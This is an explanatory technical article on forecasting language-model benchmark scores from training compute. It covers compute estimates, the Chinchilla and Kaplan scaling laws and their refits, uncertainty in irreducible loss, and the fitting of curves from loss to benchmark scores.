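# Extrapolating language-model benchmark scores across many orders of magnitude of compute

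## The quantities involved and the distances covered

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions on a very large body of text. So far, models trained with more computation have been better, and the improvement has been regular enough that people try to forecast it. They test a set of smaller models on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions), draw a curve through the scores, and extend the curve to a model that would take ten times, or a million times, as much computation.

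Developers extrapolate benchmark scores before they pay for a large training run. They typically train a model ladder, a series of small models made with one recipe, and use its results to predict how the large model will perform. OpenAI said that a large focus of its GPT-4 project was to build a system that "scales predictably" (quoted in Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*). Governments and economists also want to know what future systems will be able to do, and Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI models, makes such projections to inform research and policy.

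### Training compute

The adjustable numbers inside a model are its parameters; call their number N. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which software cuts the training text, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers usually approximate it as

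C ≈ 6ND

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. That gives

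6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

which is nearly identical to the 3.14 × 10²³ in the table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

The formula leaves out the operations that relate each token to the others in the model's window of text. Schaeffer and colleagues note that these are negligible when the model's internal width is much larger than a twelfth of the window's length. For GPT-3 (width 12,288, window 2,048 tokens), the omission is about 1.4%. For the smallest model in the same series, with a width of 768, it is about 22%. The approximation is therefore worst for small models, which provide most of forecasters' data points, but even a 22% error is minor when extrapolating across many orders of magnitude.

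Researchers plot training compute on logarithmic axes because it spans such a wide range. On a linear axis one metre long, with the largest known training run at the far end, GPT-3 would sit about 0.6 millimetres from zero, and every smaller model would be too close to it to tell apart. On a logarithmic axis, each factor of ten, called an order of magnitude (OOM), takes up the same width. Two OOMs are a factor of 100, and five are a factor of 100,000.

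In 2025 the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, with about half of that spent on the main processors. At fixed prices, using one OOM more compute would raise the cost of a $100 million run to $1 billion. But prices fall, so costs grow more slowly than compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading models grows 5 times a year and training costs grow 3.5 times a year. At those rates, training compute for leading models grows by one OOM in about 17 months, while the cost of a run rises about sixfold. Growth of five OOMs would take a little over seven years and raise the cost of a $100 million run to nearly $800 billion.

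Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data center of December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. The difference in capacity between the two sites is roughly one OOM.

### Loss, score and chance level

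Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that the developer kept out of training. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token given a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, one given 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

Developers rarely publish the loss of their leading models, but OpenAI did so in November 2026, under the name log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model, all on text from the company's own codebase. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability on the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki says that over these seemingly small steps, the models went from holding a fluent conversation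 to producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that nobody could have predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss.

Loss figures from different developers are hard to compare, because each developer trains on its own mixture of data and measures loss on its own text. Loss also cannot fall to zero, because no reader could predict a text perfectly. The irreducible loss is the level below which a fitted curve does not fall, however much compute one adds, and the reducible loss is whatever lies above that level. Pachocki concedes that OpenAI does not know the irreducible loss for its own data.

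A benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. It should be compared with the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options and close to zero when the model must write out the answer itself. A score also depends on the prompt. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and it scored 64.3% with no worked examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The score rose by about seven points with no change in the model or its training compute.

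### From compute to score

Compute affects the benchmark score through two intermediate quantities, the loss and the probabilities the model assigns to answers. More compute lowers the loss, and a lower overall loss tends to mean a higher probability on the right answer to a given question. The probabilities on the answers then determine the score.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain the last part for multiple-choice tests. For example, a model might answer a question with four options by giving the right one a probability of 0.04, among all possible continuations, and the wrong ones 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The negative natural logarithm of 0.04 is 3.2, and the average of this value over all the questions in a benchmark is the task loss, which is measured only on correct answers. The tester then discards every continuation except the four options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one,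 which gives the right option 40%. The model gets full marks for the question because this is the highest of the four. If one wrong option had a probability of 0.05 instead, the model would get no marks, but the task loss would be the same.

A forecaster can project along this chain in two ways. The direct way ignores the middle: plot score against compute and fit a curve. The curve is generally S-shaped, because scores can neither stay below chance for long nor exceed 100%. A common form is

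score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, c is the chance level, m is the point where the score is halfway between chance and perfect, and k sets how steep the climb is.

The other way is the two-step projection, which predicts loss first and then the score from the loss. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) applies this method to 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. It estimates each model's loss from its N and D with a scaling law (a fitted formula relating the two to loss), then fits S-curves from loss to score.

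*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists almost the same training compute for DeepMind's models Gopher and Chinchilla, 5.46 × 10²³ and 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. Chinchilla performed clearly better. A direct fit from compute to score predicts nearly the same score for both, whereas a two-step projection, which predicts loss first, gives them different losses. The two-step projection requires a second fitted curve, which has its own errors. Neither method by itself captures better algorithms or cleaner data, so some forecasters use effective compute, the amount an older method would have needed for the same result.

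### Fitting and extrapolating

A curve can fit existing models very well and still predict the next ones poorly. For example, two S-curves of the form above might be fitted to scores on a four-option benchmark, one with k = 1.5 and m = 24, the other with k = 1.2 and m = 25. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP, the curves never differ by more than 1.6 percentage points. That is about the size of the sampling noise on a thousand-question test, so even careful fitting would not settle which curve is right. At 10²⁴ FLOP, two OOMs further on, the first curve gives 62% and the second 42%.

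A close fit within the range of the data is weak evidence about what happens outside it. The better check is a back-test, in which researchers hide the largest models' scores, predict them from the smaller models, and measure the error. Epoch AI did this for its S-curves. But a back-test can only cover distances that the existing data span, and the longest projections go further.

Extrapolating a steady trend can mislead, as OpenAI's loss figures show. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted them against release date for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier line would have badly underestimated the models of late 2026. Because the plot is against time, the bend doesn't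 prove that the relation between compute and loss has changed. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-running investments in research and compute.

### How far the projections reach

Researchers fit their extrapolations to small models. Patel and Han (2026) trained theirs with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Schaeffer and colleagues used public model families, including Cerebras-GPT, which runs from 111 million to 13 billion parameters at about 20 training tokens per parameter. By the 6ND formula, that is 1.5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²² FLOP.

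The table lists some landmark models alongside these. The figures up to PaLM, a Google model, come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The later ones are estimates by Epoch AI, which still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | OOMs from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest LaMDA (Google) | 2022 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | −5.0 |
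| Smallest GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | −3.1 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | +0.9 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | +2.1 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | +3.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | +3.2 |

The compute estimates in the later rows vary in reliability. Meta disclosed the parameters and tokens of Llama 3.1, so 6ND applies directly. For GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated compute from the hardware and the length of the run, and it labels the result low-precision. For some other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it had too little information to do this and inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, about a third of an OOM. That error is tolerable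 for ranking models by size, but models with compute inferred this way cannot be used to fit score against compute, because the fit would partly recover the assumption behind the estimates.

GPT-3 and Grok 4 are about 3.2 OOMs apart in training compute. Epoch AI also reports growth of roughly 10,000 times (four OOMs) since 2020, based on the trend among the five largest models at each date. By either measure, a projection across five or six OOMs spans more than the growth in frontier training compute since 2020. Six OOMs above GPT-3, the starting point of a 2020 projection by Lukas Finnveden, is about 600 times the training compute of Grok 4. Five OOMs above Grok 4 is 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, which would take the Wisconsin data center nearly 900 years at the rate Lee expects for the end of 2027.

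## From training compute to loss

The step from compute to loss has the best record of any step in a projection. Loss has fallen smoothly as training compute grew by many orders of magnitude, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from far smaller runs. Over long extrapolations, this step also becomes uncertain, mostly because of the irreducible loss.

### The compute-optimal law

The most widely used scaling law for loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla. It adds three terms:

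L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is that from a limited amount of text. Researchers find the five constants E, A, a, B and b by fitting the formula to finished training runs.

Suppose a developer can afford C FLOP. Since C ≈ 6ND, more parameters mean fewer tokens: D = C/(6N). Putting this into the formula leaves the loss as a function of N alone, and the loss is lowest where the derivative is zero, which happens when

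a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

At that point 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens would, so the developer gains nothing by trading one for the other. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b))

With these values, A/N^a shrinks in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)), and B/D^b shrinks at the same rate. The reducible loss is their sum, so

L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

For the compute-optimal law, Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28, which give an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or about 0.70. The absolute gains shrink quickly. Going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.13, while going from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ lowers it by 0.02.

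The law relating compute to loss holds only for the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens. Developers who want a model that takes less compute to run often train a smaller one on more text. A forecaster then has to use the full formula for loss, with the model's actual parameter count N and token count D.

### Two answers on how to spend compute

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had published scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In their fits, the best number of parameters grew roughly as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate, about C^0.5.

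For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan's rule gives 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann's gives 3.2 times as many of each. Over six orders of magnitude, Kaplan's rule gives 24,000 times as many parameters but only 42 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann's gives 1,000 times as many of each. Early developers followed Kaplan's rule. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher, was trained on about 20.

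*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts how two later teams explained the disagreement. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) traced it to three choices: which parameters to count, how long to warm up the learning rate, and whether to tune the training settings separately for each model size. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment during training, and developers usually warm it up by raising it gradually at the start. Pearce and Song (2024) attributed the disagreement to small-scale experiments and to Kaplan's exclusion of the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary, from the parameter count.

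All of these choices affect small models most. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 768, the embedding table has 38 million parameters, almost a third of the smallest GPT-3 model. At the full GPT-3's width of 12,288, the table has 614 million parameters, about 0.35% of the total. The largest model is about 1,400 times the size of the smallest if the table is counted, and about 2,000 times if it is not. Omitting embeddings therefore makes parameters appear to grow faster with compute than they do. A fixed-length warm-up has a similar effect, because it takes up a larger share of a short run and so handicaps the small models.

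Lourie and colleagues also tried six ways of counting parameters in their own experiments, and all six gave a reasonable law. This doesn't show that Kaplan's method was sound, because they tested how well each law predicted the loss. Loss changes little near the optimum, so a law can predict it well even if its exponents give a poor split of compute between parameters and data.

Kaplan's laws have a second problem, which matters more for long projections: two of them contradict each other. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, give Kaplan's formula for parameters and data, which in simplified notation is

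L = (A/N^(p/q) + B/D)^q

with constants of its own. If N grows without limit, the first term vanishes and leaves (B/D)^q, the lowest loss that any model can reach on D tokens. Kaplan and colleagues estimated q at about 0.095. Since their rule has tokens growing as C^0.27, this lower limit falls as C^(−0.095 × 0.27), or roughly C^(−0.026). But their separate law for compute has the loss falling as C^(−0.05), almost twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. The two lines must cross, and past the crossing the compute law predicts a loss that the data law rules out.

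Kaplan and colleagues noticed this. They put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than three times the compute of GPT-3, and warned that the figure could be off by an order of magnitude either way. Over the six orders of magnitude past the crossing, one law predicts that the loss halves and the other that it falls by 30%. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) used the law for parameters and data, and noted that beyond a certain point it predicts higher compute requirements than other scaling laws do. Neither of Kaplan's laws includes an irreducible loss, so both predict that the loss can fall towards zero.

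### Refitting Hoffmann's law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways. They varied the number of tokens at fixed model sizes, varied the model size at fixed compute, and fitted the three-term formula to all the runs. The first two methods agreed with the 20 tokens per parameter used for Chinchilla, but the fitted formula implied about 70.

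In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues looked for the reason. They reconstructed 245 of the runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot to a precision of about 0.01. They then dropped five outliers with very few tokens per parameter and refitted the formula.

They found two faults. The paper rounded b to 0.28, while a comment in its source file gave 0.2849, and at 10¹¹ tokens this rounding inflates the data term by about 13%. The program that searched for the best constants also averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting value was so small that the search stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's lead authors later confirmed. The early stop also produced error bars so narrow that Hoffmann and colleagues would have needed some 600,000 training runs to justify them.

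The new fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, so all three methods now agree. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Hoffmann's advice on how to split compute between parameters and tokens still holds under various changes to the analysis.

The loss is less settled than the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. The table gives the loss that each set of constants predicts at 10²² and 10²⁸ FLOP, using the best split for that set.

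| | Hoffmann, as printed | Hoffmann, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Cut in reducible loss per OOM | 30% | 30% | 34% |
| Loss at 10²² FLOP | 2.139 | 2.115 | 2.141 |
| Loss at 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.744 | 1.743 | 1.845 |
| Reducible part at 10²⁸ FLOP | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.028 |

The losses predicted by the printed constants and the refit differ by less than 0.003 at 10²² FLOP and by 0.10 at 10²⁸, about 40 times as much. The near-perfect agreement at 10²² is partly luck, because the rounding error pushes Hoffmann's curve up to meet the refit. With the unrounded constants, the gap grows fourfold, from 0.026 at 10²² to 0.10 at 10²⁸.

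A difference of 0.10 in loss is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI's figures put at 0.08, albeit on different text. It also corresponds to a very large difference in compute. Hoffmann's printed curve reaches a loss of 1.845 at about 10²⁵ FLOP, while the refit needs a thousand times as much. On the refit, no amount of compute would bring the loss down to 1.744, because that is below its irreducible loss.

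The refit is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for E, which is as large as the reducible loss at 10²⁸ FLOP. When they kept the five outliers, E rose to 1.89, above the total loss of 1.845 that the fit without them predicts at 10²⁸ FLOP. Keeping the outliers did not change their verdict on Hoffmann's fit, but it would matter a great deal for a long-range forecast.

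### How small the models can be

Large runs are expensive, so forecasters want to fit the law to the smallest models they can. Earlier surveys had warned that laws fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues suspected that this unreliability came from poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and the number of examples per update.

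They trained models of seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, on web text selected for educational value. At each size they trained models with randomly drawn hyperparameters and kept the best results. They tried more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes (4 to 34 million parameters), 128 at each of the next two (67 and 134 million), and 64 at the largest. They fitted the three-term law to the four smallest sizes, used the next two to choose between methods, and saved the largest for the final test.

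Finding an accurate law depended on testing enough configurations at each size. With four per size, no law was visible. With 16, the points were still too noisy for a reliable fit, and with 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly. Only 256 gave an accurate law. Once a law was visible, lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error on the test models by 98%, and tuning separately for each amount of training data halved it.

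Small models need this much searching because good settings are rare for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Bits per character is the loss in base-2 logarithms, averaged over characters instead of tokens. The search ranges were very wide, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, so a researcher who starts from settings known to work would probably need fewer tries. The search also takes little compute, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

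With full tuning, the law's typical error at 268 million parameters was only about 0.0045 bits per character. But this was a modest extrapolation. Going from 34 million to 268 million parameters took about 1.8 OOMs of compute, because tokens grew along with parameters. The largest of these runs used roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than seven OOMs below Grok 4.

Lourie and colleagues tested how well the law extrapolates by fitting it several times to independent samples, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely from sample to sample.

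Fitting two model designs with separate irreducible losses or a shared one can change which design is predicted to do better at larger scales. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the standard language-model design, that differ in where they place the layers that rescale the numbers passing through the network. When they fitted a separate irreducible loss to each version, the one that did worse at every size tested appeared to overtake the other at some larger scale. When they fitted a single irreducible loss to both, it was never predicted to catch up. They judged the first result untrustworthy and preferred the version that did better near the sizes tested.

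### Why small models say little about irreducible loss

The reducible loss is a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, but researchers measure only the total loss and must know E to calculate the reducible part. E flattens the total-loss curve as compute grows. Over the range of a small ladder the flattening is slight, so a higher E combined with a steeper exponent can fit the data nearly as well.

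For example, suppose two compute-optimal curves, with E = 1.6 and E = 1.8, both pass through a loss of 3.54 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 2.60 at 10²⁰. Reducible loss falls by 28% per OOM on the first curve and 32% on the second. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the curves differ by only 0.013, and an imperfectly tuned small model could easily be off by more than that. An error of 0.1 bits per character, for instance, is nearly 0.3 nats per token at four characters per token. At 10²⁸ FLOP the two curves give losses of 1.67 and 1.84, a difference of 0.165.

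At 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly all of the predicted loss is E, the irreducible term. On Hoffmann's printed constants, the reducible part makes up 43% of the loss at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 21% at 10²² and 3% at 10²⁸. A 50% error in the reducible part would move the prediction at 10²⁸ by less than 0.03, whereas the printed and refitted values of E differ by 0.13. More small runs would reduce the noise, but training models large enough for the curve to flatten visibly would address the uncertainty in E more directly. On the same constants, the reducible part drops below a tenth of the total only at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Google used to train PaLM.

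Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much extrapolated curves can differ while still fitting real data. They took four published sets of runs, including the one Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed and one Meta produced for Llama 3. They fitted the three-term law to each set with Hoffmann's standard procedure, then searched for other constants that matched the same data at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in the set, about 2.5 OOMs. Depending on the set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

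Mlodozeniec and Frei deliberately looked for these extremes, and near the floor a small difference in loss always translates into a large factor in compute. Some of the spread also comes from poor fitting, since the standard procedure gave fitting errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But better fitting doesn't remove the problem. On an artificial data set, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75 in compute at the same distance.

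All of this assumes the three-term formula is correct. *Skaling* (2026) tests a version with one more constant, an exponent applied to the parameter and data terms together. On a full grid of runs from an earlier project called Farseer, the two formulas fitted almost equally well and had similar errors at the farthest points. When the fit used only an L-shaped part of the grid, the three-term formula's error at the farthest points was about six times that of the new formula. Forecasters are usually closer to the second situation, because their data lack the combination they care about, a very large model trained on a very large amount of text.

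## From loss to benchmark score

A forecaster needs a second curve to turn a predicted loss into a predicted score, and researchers disagree about its shape. Several shapes predict scores to within a few percentage points when the target model is one or two orders of magnitude larger than the models used for the fit. At five orders of magnitude, their predictions can differ by almost 30 points.

### Averaging over many benchmarks

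An average over many benchmarks is easier to predict than any single score. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They plotted each model's average error over 17 benchmarks (the share of questions it got wrong) against its loss L, and fitted

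error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

The three constants ε, k and γ are fitted to the data. At a very high loss, the error is close to ε. As the loss falls, the gap between ε and the error grows exponentially, so equal reductions in loss produce larger and larger reductions in error. If γ were 1, for example, each fall of 0.1 in the loss would widen the gap by about 11%.

This formula does not itself keep the predicted error above zero. The only lower limit comes from the irreducible loss E, at which the predicted error is ε − k·e^(−γE). A forecaster who gets E wrong will therefore also get the best achievable score wrong.

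Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's loss from runs that together used 300 times less compute. To predict average benchmark error, they needed runs much closer in compute to the target model. After adding a 1.4-billion-parameter model to the fit, they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point. The larger model took about 20 times as much compute as all the fitted runs combined.

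They found individual benchmarks harder to predict. They had chosen the 17 benchmarks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. This excludes the benchmarks that small models cannot do at all, which are often the ones a forecaster cares about most.

### Task loss followed by a sigmoid

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted the scores of two OLMo 2 models on eight benchmarks, one benchmark at a time. One target model had 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, and the other had 13 billion and 5 trillion. They based the predictions on a ladder of 16 smaller models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained for four different lengths from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Training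 the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 3.2% of the 7B target's compute and 1.3% of the 13B target's.

They began by fitting Hoffmann's three-term formula to the task loss of each benchmark. They measured it in bits per byte, a close relative of bits per character. For MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions on many subjects, they obtained

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

They then related task loss to score with a sigmoid, the S-curve that Meta had used in its own two-step projection for Llama 3. For MMLU this was

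score = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

When the task loss is high, the sigmoid gives a score of 26%, about the chance level for four options, and the score rises as the loss falls. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). To keep the fit from breaking down on noisy benchmarks, they also added an artificial point with a score of 100% at zero loss, so the top of the curve depends partly on an assumption.

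The table gives the errors of the whole projection in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions | Error, 7B model | Error, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |
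| Average | | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Either step can introduce error. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the predicted task loss of the 7B model was 13% off, while the score the sigmoid predicted from the true loss was less than 5% off. On OpenBookQA, the predicted task loss was only 1% off, but the sigmoid's score was 8% off.

A developer can get some warning of this before paying for the large run. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss of their largest ladder model fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Across benchmarks, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the sigmoid's error on the 7B model.

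The error also depends on how far the ladder's compute is below the target's. With the full ladder, at 3.2% of the 7B model's compute (1.5 orders of magnitude below), the MMLU prediction was off by 1.3% of the true score. With a ladder at 0.1% (3 orders of magnitude below), it was off by about 12%, or roughly 6 points. For a given budget, adding larger models to the ladder reduced the error more than training the small ones for longer.

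The fitted constants also limit the scores that can be predicted at much larger compute. The MMLU sigmoid rises to 100% only at task losses well below 0.45, but 0.45 is the lowest task loss that the other formula allows. The sigmoid gives about 77% there, so the projection can never predict a higher score, however much compute is used. For OpenBookQA the same calculation gives a maximum of about 50%, and the 7B model already scored about 49%. These limits come from irreducible losses that Bhagia and colleagues estimated from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and small models provide little information about irreducible loss. The problem hardly matters when extrapolating over 1.5 OOMs, but it could determine the forecast over five.

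The question format also limits the method. In these tests, the model saw each option separately, and the tester ranked the options by their loss. Developers also test models by listing the options in the prompt and asking for a letter, but small models answer such questions at random, so their scores can't be used to fit the sigmoid. To predict MMLU scores in this format, Bhagia and colleagues had to fit the sigmoid to the target models' own checkpoints, from the first half of the 7B run and the first quarter of the 13B run. The predictions were within 0.4 points, but they could only be made once the large runs were under way.

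### When loss can stand in for capability

A two-step projection assumes that models with the same loss will get the same score. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested part of this assumption on more than 6,000 checkpoints. They compared each model's loss on general text, L, with its task loss, and found that the two followed

task loss = E₂ + K·(L − E₁)^κ

where E₁ and E₂ are the irreducible levels of the two losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. They then changed one ingredient of the training at a time to see whether the curve moved. A change of training text moved it a long way. A change of architecture, or of the software that cuts text into tokens, usually moved it slightly, and changes in model size or training settings hardly moved it at all.

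The training text had a large effect on task loss in two of their models. Both have 421 million parameters, use Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. One was trained on C4, a general collection of web pages, and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. Their average losses over five kinds of general text were almost the same, at 3.61 and 3.63, but their average task losses over five benchmarks were 4.75 and 3.88. On MMLU, their task losses were 5.04 and 2.14. A transformer of about the same size trained on C4 had an average task loss of 4.78, very close to the 4.75 of the Mamba model trained on the same text.

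Loss can therefore serve as a proxy for capability as long as the training data stays the same, as it does within one ladder. If a developer improves the data between the ladder and the large run, or a forecaster pools models from several developers, models with the same loss can get very different benchmark scores.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured task loss rather than scores, so they did not test the last step, from task loss to score, where the wrong options matter too. But task loss can show progress that the score does not. One of their Mamba models never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, yet its task loss followed the fitted curve throughout.

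New training methods could also move the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding layers to a model during training changed the relationship between its loss and its scores. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found that growing a model this way also makes loss fall faster with compute. Their grown model with 7.4 billion parameters matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on the CORE collection of benchmarks, with about 20 times less compute. At that scale, growth reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 1.8 compared with a standard transformer, so most of the difference must come from other changes in training since 2020. A curve fitted to the GPT-3 models would not have predicted any of this difference.

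### A power law from compute to score

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss and fitted scores directly to compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the score rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1:

Q = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The fit has only two constants per benchmark, A and α. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by the same factor. If that factor were one half, a model family that started at Q = 10% would rise to 32%, 56% and 75% over the next three tenfold increases.

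This curve is S-shaped but lopsided when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It is steepest at Q = 37%, rather than halfway up like a sigmoid, and approaches 100% more slowly.

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main test, they used 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the curve to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. They left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores varied too much and disturbed the fit.

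The error averaged 2.0 points across 12 benchmarks. It was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions (0.5 points), and largest on GSM8K, a set of math word problems (5.6 points).

Krajewski and colleagues also tried two-step projections on their own data. The average error was 1.5 points for the direct power law, 4.7 for task loss followed by a sigmoid, and 4.4 for task loss followed by a straight line. They attribute the larger two-step errors to compounding, since the second curve can enlarge any mistake in the predicted loss.

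Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. When they merged their two steps into a single formula, the average error rose above 30 points. But they fitted that formula's seven constants to only 16 finished models. On CommonsenseQA the fit failed so badly that the predicted score did not depend on the model's size. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to many more runs. They also kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, so compute alone determined both N and D, and a direct fit lost no information by leaving them out. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that the number of constants per data point matters more than the number of steps.

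For models with different token-to-parameter ratios, Krajewski and colleagues replaced the right-hand side with A/N^α + B/D^β. Its average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points.

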